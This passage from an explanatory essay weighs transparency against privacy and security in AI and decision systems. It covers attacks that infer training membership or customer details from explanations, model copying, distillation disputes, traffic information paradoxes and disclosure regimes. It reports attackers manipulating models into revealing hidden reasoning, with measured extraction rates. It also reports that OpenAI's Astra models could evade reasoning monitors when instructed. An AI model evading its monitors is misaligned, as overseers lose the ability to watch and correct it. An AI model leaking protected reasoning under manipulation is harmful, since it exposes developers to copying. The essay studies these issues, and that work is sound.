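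Another study, which Oksuz and colleagues consider a cleaner comparison, trained copies of image classifiers with and without explanations, using the same basic design. Explanations raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points, depending on the images.

### Was this person in the training data?

Membership in a training set is sensitive when everyone in it has something private in common. Suppose a lender trains a model only on people who have had debt counselling. Anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the data also learns that the neighbour has had debt counselling.

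Counterfactuals may reveal whether a person's record was in the training data, because training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the records it learns from. A refused applicant whose record was in the training data may therefore need a larger change to win approval than a similar applicant whose record was not. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) tested whether an attacker could use this difference to identify training records from a single counterfactual per person. In the more sophisticated version, the attacker also trains practice models on similar data to learn how large a change is usually needed by people whose records were not in the training data.

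They measured success by *AUC*, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the attack rates a random person from the training data as more likely to be in it than a random person from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. The table shows the range across their two attacks and up to three ways of generating counterfactuals.

| Training data | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
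|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 0.487 | 0.679 |
| Census incomes | 0.497 | 0.510 |
| Diabetes patients | 0.500 | 0.505 |

Most of these results are close to guessing. The highest came from a method that uses a generative model to suggest realistic changes. With this method, people in the training data needed smaller changes than outsiders, which contradicts the theory. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that generative models tend to produce examples close to the records they learned from. An attacker would first have to find out whether people in the training data needed smaller or larger changes.

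An average can also hide a serious risk to a few people. In the setting with the highest AUC, an attack correctly flagged 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the people outside it. With 5,000 people in each group, it would flag about 257 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 84% of its flags would be right. But if only one in 100 of the people tested had been in the training data, about 5% of its flags would be right.

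### Recovering a customer's details from a report

An explanation can be unsafe to share even after a company removes a customer's income from it. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) show why in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*. They tested explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM that use Shapley values, on which SHAP is based.

The attacker first submits records of their own, collects the explanations, and uses these pairs to train a small network that estimates a record from its explanation. The attacker then needs a customer's report, which the customer may have posted online or the company may have sent to a contractor. The network estimates the customer's details from the report.

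With 100 queries and a set of records similar to the customer's, an attacker's average error was about 10% of each feature's range. If incomes ran from 0 to 200,000 euros, for example, that would be 20,000 euros. An attacker without such records could still recover at least 30% of the details, with an average error of about 14%.

An attacker can partly guess private values because records resemble one another, so an attack's error should be compared with the error from guessing. In one test on census data, the attack's average error was 7.7%, compared with 19.3% for values drawn at random from the population. The same attack on LIME explanations did barely better than guessing, so the result does not apply to every kind of explanation. The researchers used their own models and public datasets, and did not expose any company's customers.

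The attack worked best on the features that mattered most to the prediction, which are also the ones an explanation is supposed to highlight. Explanations can even reveal facts that the model never received. In another study in the review, researchers removed people's race or sex from the data but could still infer it from the explanations, because other features were correlated with it.

### Defences and their costs

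Each defence protects only some of the people and organisations at risk:

| Defence | What it can protect | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in explanations | The model, the training data or the applicant's details, depending on the attack | Less accurate explanations; attackers may average out the noise |
| Differential privacy | People in the training data | Less accurate predictions; possibly worse advice for applicants |
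| Coarser explanations | The model and the applicant's details | Applicants cannot calculate what to change or check the result |
| Query limits | The model | Attackers can use many accounts; auditors also need many queries |
| Restricting access to reports and deleting old ones | The applicant's details | No protection once an applicant shares the report |

Suppose the lender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the reported weight of 5. One report might show 3 or 7. But if an attacker averages 100 reports, each with fresh noise, the typical error falls to

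2 ÷ √100 = 0.2

Adding noise to explanations, or altering them in similar ways, may work against one attack but do little against another. According to Oksuz and colleagues, one study reduced membership leakage by between 46.5% and 95% while making explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. In another study, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of an attacker's copy of the model by less than one percentage point.

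*Differential privacy* offers a mathematical guarantee. It adds carefully chosen randomness so that including or leaving out any one person's record has only a limited effect on the result. A number called ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if the method for generating counterfactuals meets this standard, an attacker's accuracy, averaged over members and outsiders, cannot exceed

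½ + (1 − e^(−ε)) ÷ 2

This is about 55% when ε is 0.1 and 82% when ε is 1, so a system can be "differentially private" and still offer fairly weak protection. Strong protection usually makes the model less accurate and may also move the decision boundary, so that some applicants must change more to be approved.

The guarantee covers only people in the training data. It would not protect the customers in Luo and colleagues' scenario, because their details are inputs to an already trained model. It also does not stop a rival from copying the model.

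Query limits can hinder audits. An auditor who submits hundreds of pairs of invented applicants to test for age discrimination looks much like a rival trying to copy the formula. An attacker can avoid attention by spreading 1,000 queries over 100 accounts, while an auditor who works openly would reach the limit.

### Why switching explanations off is not enough

A company that stops giving explanations can still leak the same information through its predictions. If the lender reports only scores, an attacker can work out all three weights from four scores by submitting one application and then raising each input by one unit in turn. For a complex model, the attacker can train a copy on the predictions and generate explanations from the copy. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks of this kind that worked better with explanations from the copy than with predictions alone.

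Switching explanations off also does not protect reports that customers have already shared or attackers have already stolen. Refused applicants would lose their chance to find errors, and the lender would often break laws that entitle applicants to reasons for a refusal.

### Why AI companies hide their models' reasoning

The written reasoning of language models raises a similar problem. A developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*. The model being trained learns more from answers that include the steps leading to them. Many companies therefore hide the raw reasoning or show users only a summary.

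OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* argues for protecting this text because it can help others reproduce the model's abilities and may contain information that the model withheld from its final answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents this as a safety issue, particularly in cybersecurity.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that student models OpenAI trained on coding and defensive security tasks did better when they learned from exact reasoning than from summaries. This supports hiding the exact text but does not show that summaries are safe to release.

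In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers may still find methods the tests did not include. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a flaw that had let researchers move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another.

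### The dispute over Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate way for AI companies to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* recounts an early case, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "inappropriately" using OpenAI's models to train its own model, R1.

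In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, so such a campaign is hard to stop by limiting each account.

In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the extraction of reasoning among their tactics. The agencies said that distillation was central to these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

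OpenAI then announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it had first observed in July. The people behind the campaign had manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

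Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Martindale adds that developers can also buy conversations other people have had with a model, which is harder to prevent than direct attacks.

The American companies compete with the ones they accuse, and outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Even an accurate count of exchanges would not show how much those exchanges contributed to a Chinese model. Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. That is a real safety concern, but it also supports the secrecy that protects Anthropic's business.

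### What users and researchers lose

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what an AI agent did. The first sign that an agent is going wrong is often in its reasoning, so a customer who cannot read it may notice the problem only after the agent has deleted something important.

OpenAI uses the same reasoning text for its own monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company considers reasoning a potentially richer signal than actions and final answers alone. OpenAI calls preserving this monitoring a core research goal, although it found that its Astra models could evade the monitors when researchers told them to. Customers who run OpenAI's agents get a weaker version of this safety tool.

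When developers hide a model's reasoning from the public, independent researchers lose a way to check whether that reasoning is faithful. For example, the larger study of planted hints used open-weight models, whose reasoning anyone can read. Researchers could not run the same test on a model that shows them only summaries. Developers can still share the full reasoning privately, as OpenAI did when it gave unedited reasoning to the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

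### Does it help attackers to know about a defence?

Transparency can also conflict with security when a company discloses how it protects a model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026; first released in 2025) studied the effect of disclosing only whether an image classifier has a defence.

These attacks use *adversarial examples*, images with changes too small for people to notice but large enough to make a classifier fail. An attacker without access to the target can design the changes on a substitute model and hope that they also work on the target. Developers can train a model to resist such changes, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

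Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers generally did better when their substitute model and the target were both defended or both undefended. The table shows the share of images that the target misclassified under one of these attacks.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the company reveals its choice, its best option is the defended model. The attacker then uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the choice is secret, the company can do slightly better by using the undefended model 21.5% of the time, because the attacker can no longer be sure which substitute to use. Against a defended substitute, the expected error rate is

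0.215 × 34.84% + 0.785 × 36.41% ≈ 36.07%

An attacker gets the same result with an undefended substitute, so secrecy gains the company about a third of a percentage point. Fenaux and colleagues found that transparency had some disadvantage in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, ranging from 0.02 to 1.04 points.

These losses are small compared with the benefit of having a defence. In the example, a company that openly uses the defended model has an error rate almost 22 points lower than one that openly uses the undefended model. The loss also depends on what the company reveals. It could announce that it picks the undefended model at random 21.5% of the time and lose nothing, provided attackers cannot tell which model will process their image.

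The same study illustrates a security benefit of openness. Fenaux and colleagues could use defended models as substitutes, which earlier tests had not done, because other researchers had published theirs. On one set of small images, the most effective attack with an undefended substitute raised a defended model's error rate by 4.6 points. With a defended substitute, the increase was 17.2 points. Developers who relied on the earlier tests had underestimated the danger to their defended models.

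## Can accurate information leave everyone worse off?

Accurate information can do harm even when nobody misuses it. This can happen when people's choices have harmful side effects for others, which economists call *externalities*. For example, a driver who joins a busy road slows down everyone behind, but usually considers only their own journey when choosing a route. Better information helps each driver find their own best route, which may not be best for drivers as a group.

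### Six cars and a hidden road

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer, a result known as Braess's paradox. Kelly's *The Mathematics of Traffic in Networks* illustrates it with a small example adapted from earlier work by Braess and others. Weller applies the paradox to information by supposing that the extra road always existed but drivers didn't know about it.

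Six cars travel from s to t, passing through either u or v. The delay on each road, here in minutes, depends on the number of cars using it, *x*:

| Road | Delay |
|---|---|
| s–u and v–t | 10*x* |
| u–t and s–v | *x* + 50 |

Each route combines a short road that clogs easily with a long one that traffic hardly affects. Three cars take each route, and every journey takes

10 × 3 + (3 + 50) = 83 minutes

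No driver gains by switching, because a driver who moved to the other route would be the fourth car on both of its roads and would take 10 × 4 + (4 + 50) = 94 minutes.

Now suppose everyone learns about a link from u to v with a delay of *x* + 10. The link lets drivers use both short roads and avoid both long ones. The table shows what happens as drivers switch one at a time.

| | s–u–t | s–v–t | s–u–v–t |
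|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the link | 3 cars, 83 minutes | 3 cars, 83 minutes | No cars |
| One driver switches from s–u–t | 2 cars, 82 minutes | 3 cars, 93 minutes | 1 car, 81 minutes |
| Another switches from s–v–t | 2 cars, 92 minutes | 2 cars, 92 minutes | 2 cars, 92 minutes |

The first driver saves 2 minutes but adds 10 minutes to each of three other journeys, because four cars now use v–t. One of those three drivers then switches too and saves 1 minute, after which everyone's journey takes 92 minutes.

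No driver can now save time by changing route alone, a situation traffic engineers call a *Wardrop equilibrium*. A driver who switched from the link to either of the old routes would take 40 + 53 = 93 minutes, and a driver who switched from an old route to any other would take 103. As Kelly points out, all six drivers would be better off if they agreed to avoid the link. But each of them could then save 2 minutes by breaking the agreement.

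### Daily news about roadworks

In another version, which Weller also takes from Kelly, everyone knows about the link, but there is a 50% chance that roadworks will add 30 minutes to the time it takes. If nobody knows whether there are roadworks that day, drivers expect the link to take *x* + 25 minutes. The first driver to try it would take 30 + 26 + 40 = 96 minutes on average for the whole trip, so everyone stays on the old routes, which take 83 minutes.

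Suppose an app now tells everyone each morning whether the link is clear. On days with roadworks, drivers avoid it and take 83 minutes. On clear days they use it and take 92. Their average is

(83 + 92) ÷ 2 = 87.5 minutes

The app is always right, and each driver is sensible to follow it, but because of it everyone loses an average of 4.5 minutes a day. Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues call this kind of effect the Online Information Paradox (*An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, 2017).

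Telling only some drivers about the link helps some and hurts others. If just one driver uses it, that driver takes 81 minutes while three others take 93. Weller also describes a variant in which the short roads can take a few extra cars without slowing down. Telling a small group then helps everyone, because fewer cars use the long roads, but telling all drivers still makes everyone worse off. A mapping company could use this argument to defend giving faster routes to a privileged few. Weller suggests that choosing those drivers at random might be fair.

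### When more information cannot hurt

Kelly's example depends on how much traffic there is. The same calculation for other numbers of cars gives these journey times:

| Cars | Link unknown | Link known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 6 | 83 minutes | 92 minutes |
| 10 | 105 minutes | 105 minutes |

With two cars, both drivers use the link and save 9 minutes. With ten cars, the short roads are so slow that nobody wants to use both, so the information makes no difference.

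Whether more information can hurt drivers also depends on the layout of the roads. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) studied drivers who know different sets of roads, and asked when those who learn about more roads could end up with longer journeys as a result. They proved that this can never happen, whatever the delays, if every route from start to finish includes at least one road that no other route uses, or if the network is a chain of such networks joined end to end. In every other layout, it happens for some set of delays.

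Without the link, Kelly's network is safe because its two routes share no roads. A two-way link would add the routes s–u–v–t and s–v–u–t. Each road on s–u–t would then also belong to another route, so the network would no longer be safe.

A town with two roads into the centre, two roads out and a bypass also fails the test. Acemoglu and colleagues expect few real road networks to pass it, and conclude that route guidance may make traffic worse. However, failing the test shows only that guidance would cause harm under some patterns of delay, and a town's actual delays may not fit any of them.

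Partial information can be riskier than complete information. If only one group of drivers lacks information and it learns about every road, so that everyone is fully informed, the paradox can occur only where two routes can use the same road in opposite directions. It therefore cannot occur in the town with the bypass. The conclusion also depends on what counts as harm. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) finds that under a different definition of performance, the paradox does not occur in any network.

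### Evidence from laboratories and cities

People fall into Braess's paradox in experiments. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) describes one in which participants repeatedly chose routes through a network, first without an added link and then with it. They settled into the predicted pattern both times, and the link made them worse off. Gisches compared people who saw everyone's choices and results with people who saw only their own results. Both groups ended up near the equilibrium, so the fuller information did not help people avoid it.

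Traffic information can become more useful as people gain experience with it. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2025) tested the effect of information about past congestion. Giving it to everyone made outcomes less efficient at first, but more efficient in the long run than giving it to nobody. A short trial could therefore make a traffic app look harmful even if it would eventually help.

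Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. Kelly, in *Network routing*, says the paradox may have occurred when planners redeveloped the centre of Stuttgart, and mentions reports that some road closures had surprisingly little effect on traffic. In those cases the roads changed, not what drivers knew, and other things may have changed at the same time.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records of real trips and routes from six navigation services, including Google Maps, run by four companies. The share of drivers who followed a service's advice varied from 0% to 100% across simulations, while the rest took roughly the fastest route, with some random error.

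As more drivers followed the advice, they crowded onto fewer roads. At full adoption, the number of road segments in use fell by 4% to 14%, depending on the city and service. The services usually reduced carbon dioxide emissions in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the results differed between cities. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19% to 22% at full adoption by moving drivers onto major roads that had been fairly empty. In Rome, where the recommended roads were already busy, four of the six services eventually raised emissions to between 0.5% and 9.1% above the level with no adoption. A service designed to save fuel followed much the same pattern as the others, because it too planned each trip separately.

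The simulation shows how advice that is good for one driver can become worse as more people follow it. But it measured emissions, not whether every driver lost time, so it does not establish that Braess's paradox occurred. Cornacchia and colleagues also used routes based on typical traffic. With live data, the services might have spread drivers out as roads filled up.

### Tolls and coordination

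Like hiding the link, charging a toll to use it could restore the 83-minute journeys. The first driver to use the link saves 2 minutes, so a toll that drivers consider as bad as a 3-minute delay would keep them off it. Nobody would have to pay the toll, and everyone could still know about the link.

Kelly gives a general formula for networks in which the best solution is less obvious. Each driver pays for the delay they cause others:

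toll on a road = number of cars × extra delay that one more car causes each of them

With three cars on each route, the toll would be 3 × 10 = 30 on a short road and 3 × 1 = 3 on a long one. A driver on either old route would face 83 minutes of delay plus tolls worth 33 minutes, a total of 116. The total for a driver using the link would be at least 130, so nobody would use it. However, 116 is worse than the 92 minutes drivers face without tolls. Drivers gain only if the government returns enough of the money or spends it on something they value.

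New York City now charges drivers to enter part of Manhattan. Métropolitiques' *Congestion Pricing's Unexpected Winners* (2026) describes research that found the toll also eased traffic in the outer boroughs and neighbouring counties. This supports tolls as a remedy for congestion in general, though not specifically for congestion caused by information.

Another remedy is to coordinate the advice. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment by Google in ten US cities. The researchers chose about 100 congested stretches of road in each city. On some days, Google Maps steered drivers away from these stretches whenever another route took a similar time, and on other days it gave its usual advice.

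The change affected under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen stretches and by 0.35% across all the roads affected, including those that received the diverted traffic. People who did not use the app benefited too. These gains are small, and Google was testing its own product. The experiment also compared two kinds of advice and did not test what happens when drivers have none. Still, it suggests that an app can reduce the harm from individual route planning with little disadvantage to the drivers it diverts.

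Nagurney (2020) notes that Braess's paradox occurs only when users act without cooperating. Six driverless cars under a single controller could all have information about the link and still leave it empty. If six companies each programmed one car to minimise its own journey time, each journey would take 92 minutes, as it does with human drivers.

### Watching what someone does

Information can also do harm by changing the behaviour of the person it describes. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat considers a *principal*, such as an investor, who employs an *agent*, such as a fund manager. According to Weller, Prat finds that the principal benefits from seeing the consequences of the agent's actions, but that seeing the actions themselves can leave the principal worse off, because the agent may ignore useful private information and do what people expect a capable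 agent to do.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a well-known share beats an obscure one 70% of the time. Able managers can always tell which will do better, while the others do no better than tossing a coin. If 100 managers of each kind follow their own judgement, they choose as follows:

| | Buy the well-known share | Buy the obscure share |
|---|---|---|
| Able managers | 70 | 30 |
| Other managers | 50 | 50 |
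| Proportion who are able | 58% | 38% |

An investor who sees the purchase before the result will reasonably think less of a manager who bought the obscure share. A manager who fears losing the client therefore has a reason to buy the well-known share, even when they know it will do worse. If all able managers do this, they pick the better share 70% of the time instead of always. An investor who saw only the results would not give them this reason to buy the well-known share.

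Prat uses this argument to explain an earlier finding that US pension funds did worse in the stock market than mutual funds. Pension fund clients often meet their managers and hear about their strategy, while mutual fund investors typically see only the returns. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence at best. Prat also discusses US presidents' right to keep some deliberations private. In the Watergate case, the Supreme Court observed that "those who expect public dissemination of their remarks may well temper candor".

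The invented lender could face the same problem with its loan officers. An officer may know that a nurse who recently changed hospitals is a safe borrower, even though the software recommends refusing the loan. If managers review every disagreement with the software, the officer may refuse the loan to avoid attention. Judging officers by how many of their loans are repaid would encourage them to use what they know, but the results take years and don't include good borrowers the officers refused. A manager who waits for those results may also miss an officer who is breaking the law.

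### Visible group markers

In 2006, Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a simulation of how favouritism can evolve. As Weller describes it, each agent, or simulated individual, belongs to one of four tribes that others can recognise and follows one of four strategies: help everyone, help nobody, help only its own tribe, or help only other tribes. Successful agents leave more descendants. After many rounds, almost all agents help only their own tribe, and this holds across a wide range of settings.

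Suppose that when one agent helps another, the helper loses 1 point and the recipient gains 3. Two members of the same tribe who help each other both gain 2. When an agent that favours its own tribe meets an agent from another tribe that helps everyone, the first gains 3 and the second loses 1. Agents that favour their own tribe therefore benefit from cooperating within it and also take advantage of generous outsiders. Once favouritism has spread, agents from different tribes refuse to help each other and get nothing, although both would gain 2 by cooperating.

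Without visible markers, agents could not favour their own tribe, but they would not necessarily help everyone instead. Agents save a point each time they don't help, so cooperation within tribes might collapse too. The simulation leaves out laws, friendships across groups and most other influences on how people treat one another, so it shows only that visible markers can produce discrimination.

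Weller relates the simulation to the common practice of removing race or gender from the data a model uses. This can fail because the model may infer the missing information from other data. Weller sees no general answer to whether hiding such information leads to better outcomes.

Rules can discourage favouritism without hiding the markers. In the point example, refusing to help an outsider saves only 1, so a fine of 2 for refusing would make helping worthwhile. But whoever enforces the rule has to know which tribe each agent belongs to. Similarly, the loan formula did not use age, but its auditor needed applicants' ages to find that it refused far more of the young people who would have repaid.

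## Who should see what?

An auditor may need applicants' ages to check a lender for discrimination, but the lender need not publish them. *Tiered disclosure* gives different audiences different information under different conditions. Cofone and Strandburg divide the decision into what to disclose, to whom, when, and on what legal terms. For example, a lender could publish its approval rates every year, send each refused applicant their own record immediately, and show an auditor its approval formula under a confidentiality agreement.

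### A standard with five audiences

In March 2022, the engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 7001-2021, a standard that grades transparency separately for five groups. In the draft described by Winfield and colleagues, each level from 1 to 5 is a requirement that an assessor can check, such as a data recorder in a robot. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the levels in the final version range from minimally acceptable to stringent.

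To show how an assessment works, Winfield and colleagues invented RoboTED, a talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet connection. The assessor takes one group at a time and records the evidence for each level. The table compares RoboTED's results with sample levels from the draft.

| Group | Sample level | RoboTED's result |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 3: the robot explains its last action when asked | 1 and 2: a manual for parents and an interactive online guide |
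| General public | 1: the robot identifies itself as a machine | 1: it announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 3: the manufacturer supplies a simulation of the robot | 2: a description of the robot and how the manufacturer tested it |
| Accident investigators | 4: the robot logs the reasons for its main decisions | 2: it logs sensor readings, commands and movements |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4: the company keeps full records of its quality and ethics checks | 2: an ethical risk assessment |

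RoboTED originally had no data recorder. Its result for investigators assumes that the designers added one after a risk assessment pointed out the gap.

For most groups, each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Winfield and colleagues say the standard covers loan recommendation systems, although their sample levels for users and investigators are for robots. Suppose the lender logs every input, score and reason, but in its own file format. On the robot scale for investigators, it would reach only level 2, because level 3 requires a standard format. Recording reasons is part of level 4, so it would not count until the lender met level 3.

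A product complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a manufacturer could claim compliance just by providing a user manual. Winfield and colleagues call a claim of compliance without further detail misleading and want manufacturers to report the full set of results. They leave the choice of suitable levels to a risk assessment, since a driverless car needs more transparency than a music recommender.

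In the loan example, the five groups leave out the refused applicant, who is neither the system's user nor a bystander. The assessor also checks only whether a feature exists, not whether it helps anyone. A loan officer could have a working "why" button and still accept every wrong recommendation.

### Whose interests does secrecy serve?

Cofone and Strandburg treat the question of what a company may keep secret as a *principal-agent problem*, like the one between investors and fund managers. The principal is the public, which cannot fully observe its agents' work. The agents include government offices, and private lenders, employers and landlords also count because anti-discrimination laws give them duties to the public.

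Agents can fail the public when they design a system. They may spend too little on accuracy, because other people suffer from the mistakes, or concentrate on the mistakes that people notice. The public blames a court for releasing a defendant who reoffends, but rarely hears about one whom the court detained needlessly. Automation does not remove these incentives. Amazon developed software to make hiring more neutral, but trained it on the company's past hiring, and the software put women at a disadvantage.

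Agents also have reason to resist disclosure, because they bear its costs, such as lawsuits and lost business, while the public gets most of the benefit. A company with a poor system may therefore claim trade secrecy as readily as one with a brilliant system.

This is why Cofone and Strandburg want companies to start by disclosing their error profiles and outcomes by group. A system that is right 90% of the time overall could be right for 97% of one group and only 65% of another, if the second group makes up about 22% of the people it judges.

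A company would have to justify such a difference or disclose more. The same would apply if it made one kind of error far more often than the other.

In the audit example, the lender refused an estimated 56% of the under-30s who would have repaid, compared with 19% of older people who would have. The lender might reply that defaults are expensive. When it lent to a random sample of the refused under-30s, 75% repaid. Lending to this group breaks even when

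0.75 × profit on a repaid loan = 0.25 × loss on a default

The refusals therefore save the lender money only if a default costs more than three times what a repaid loan earns. If it costs only twice as much, the lender is turning away a profitable group and needs a better justification. Even if it costs five times as much, a regulator could ask whether another measure would predict repayment just as well as years in the job while excluding fewer young people.

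### The case for trade secrets

Secrecy can also encourage invention. Suppose a software firm spends €1 million on a more accurate loan formula and earns €400,000 a year from it. If a rival copies the formula after one year and takes all the customers, the firm loses €600,000 and has little reason to try again. It needs to keep the formula secret for 2.5 years to recover its costs, or five if only half of such projects succeed. If nobody invests, applicants lose too, because lenders keep refusing people who would repay.

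Cofone and Strandburg find this argument strongest for highly accurate commercial systems, which probably required real investment and are worth copying. It is weaker when a government commissions software, because the contract already pays for the work. Patents or the advantage of being first can also reward some inventors without secrecy. Buyers often cannot judge a decision system's quality even after using it, so the market may reward the wrong inventions if error rates stay secret.

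Trade secrecy normally has a limit, because rivals can legally work out a secret for themselves. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this is nearly impossible for many decision systems, because the results are scattered among the people judged and one company may hold all the relevant data. Their claim is too strong for systems that anyone can query, since researchers have copied such models from their outputs. Developers of these systems may have less time to recover their costs than Cofone and Strandburg assume.

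Delayed disclosure is one compromise. The firm could publish error rates from the start and the full formula after five years.

### Weak points in the proposal

The proposal depends on someone deciding how large a difference must be before a company has to explain it. Chance alone can produce sizeable differences. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in every group. In a group with only 40 creditworthy applicants, the standard error of the observed rate is

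√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.06, or 6 percentage points

An observed rate of 30% would not be very surprising. The figures are therefore least reliable for small minorities, who may need the protection most. To calculate them, a lender must either collect sensitive data on which group each applicant belongs to or guess.

Approval rates, the fallback for lenders that cannot estimate their errors, are easy to count but can differ between groups for legitimate reasons.

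Companies could also manipulate the figures if a gap in error rates triggers further disclosure. The lender could close its gap by wrongly refusing 56% of older applicants too, which would help nobody. Regulators would need to look at each group's error rate as well as the difference between groups.

### Showing secrets to a court

Courts have long had ways to examine secrets without publishing them. Under a *protective order*, the opposing side's lawyers and experts may see confidential material but not pass it on. The newspapers suing OpenAI received ChatGPT logs this way. In an *in-camera* review, only the judge sees the material. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, a court or data protection authority can examine a credit agency's secrets and decide how much to show the applicant.

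A protective order is usually a better way to find faults than a judge's private review, because the opposing side's experts have a reason to look for them. A judge may lack the statistical training and the time. In the Idaho case, the plaintiffs' experts found the errors in the state's formula.

### Access for researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data without a lawsuit. It applies to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as such a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers who study systemic risks can obtain publicly visible data, or apply under stricter conditions for data that is not public (European Commission, 2025).

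Researchers who want non-public data need approval from the regulator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland. According to Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, whose talk Bruns (2026) summarises in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, applicants must work at an academic institution, have no commercial interests, meet data security standards and apply separately for each platform.

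The scheme opened on 28 October 2025, and a team that included two participants in a pilot of the procedure applied the same day. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) recounts that the Irish regulator rejected the application in February for failing five of the seven conditions, including proof that the team was independent of commercial interests. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Katrin Weller said they had approved none.

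Careful vetting is reasonable because the data may include profiles of individual users. Platforms argued that researchers might mishandle such data, although Katrin Weller pointed out that the same platforms regularly sell data. But the scheme had approved nobody in almost eleven months, so the public had not yet received any of the research it was meant to make possible.

A legal right to data still has an advantage over a company's permission, which the company can withdraw. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later. Under the Act, the Commission can punish a platform that refuses access, and it has already fined X while enforcing the rules on public data.

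### Two versions of a report

Some rules require a full report for regulators and a shorter one for the public. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send regulators a full account of how they manage systemic risks, along with a report on each model that poses such risks. They publish summaries when these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove security details and commercial secrets. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the full account must also set out who is responsible for managing the risks.

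California's SB 53 works similarly. A developer publishes a safety framework and sends a state office confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. If it redacts a document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

Readers of a summary cannot tell whether it is fair unless someone compares it with the full report, as METR did with Anthropic's. A regulator that receives both versions could routinely publish a short statement on whether the summary gives an accurate impression.

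### Proving that a company followed its rule

Cryptography can prove that a company followed a rule without revealing the rule. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed this for automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). In the loan example, it would work as follows:

1. The lender publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters calculated from its formula and a long random number. The string does not reveal the formula, but the lender cannot later substitute another formula that matches it. Without the random number, a rival could try likely weights until the string matched.
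2. With each refusal, the lender sends a *zero-knowledge proof*. The applicant's software can use it to check that the committed formula gives this applicant a score below 60, without learning anything else about the formula.

Voting software already uses this kind of proof. In February 2020, voters in Fulton, Wisconsin, tried Microsoft's ElectionGuard, which encrypts votes and produces proofs that the total is correct. People can check the count without learning how their neighbours voted.

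Such a proof would prevent the lender from secretly using a harsher formula for some applicants. It would not reveal that a bank had wrongly recorded a missed payment, or show that five points for each year in a job is fair. The lender would also have to limit what it proves, because a few exact scores would be enough to work out the weights. For large AI models, producing a proof takes far more computing power than running the model.

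### Dividing up the loan scorer's information

The lender and its software developer could combine these methods as follows:

| Role | What it receives | Form | Remaining danger | Measurement of success |
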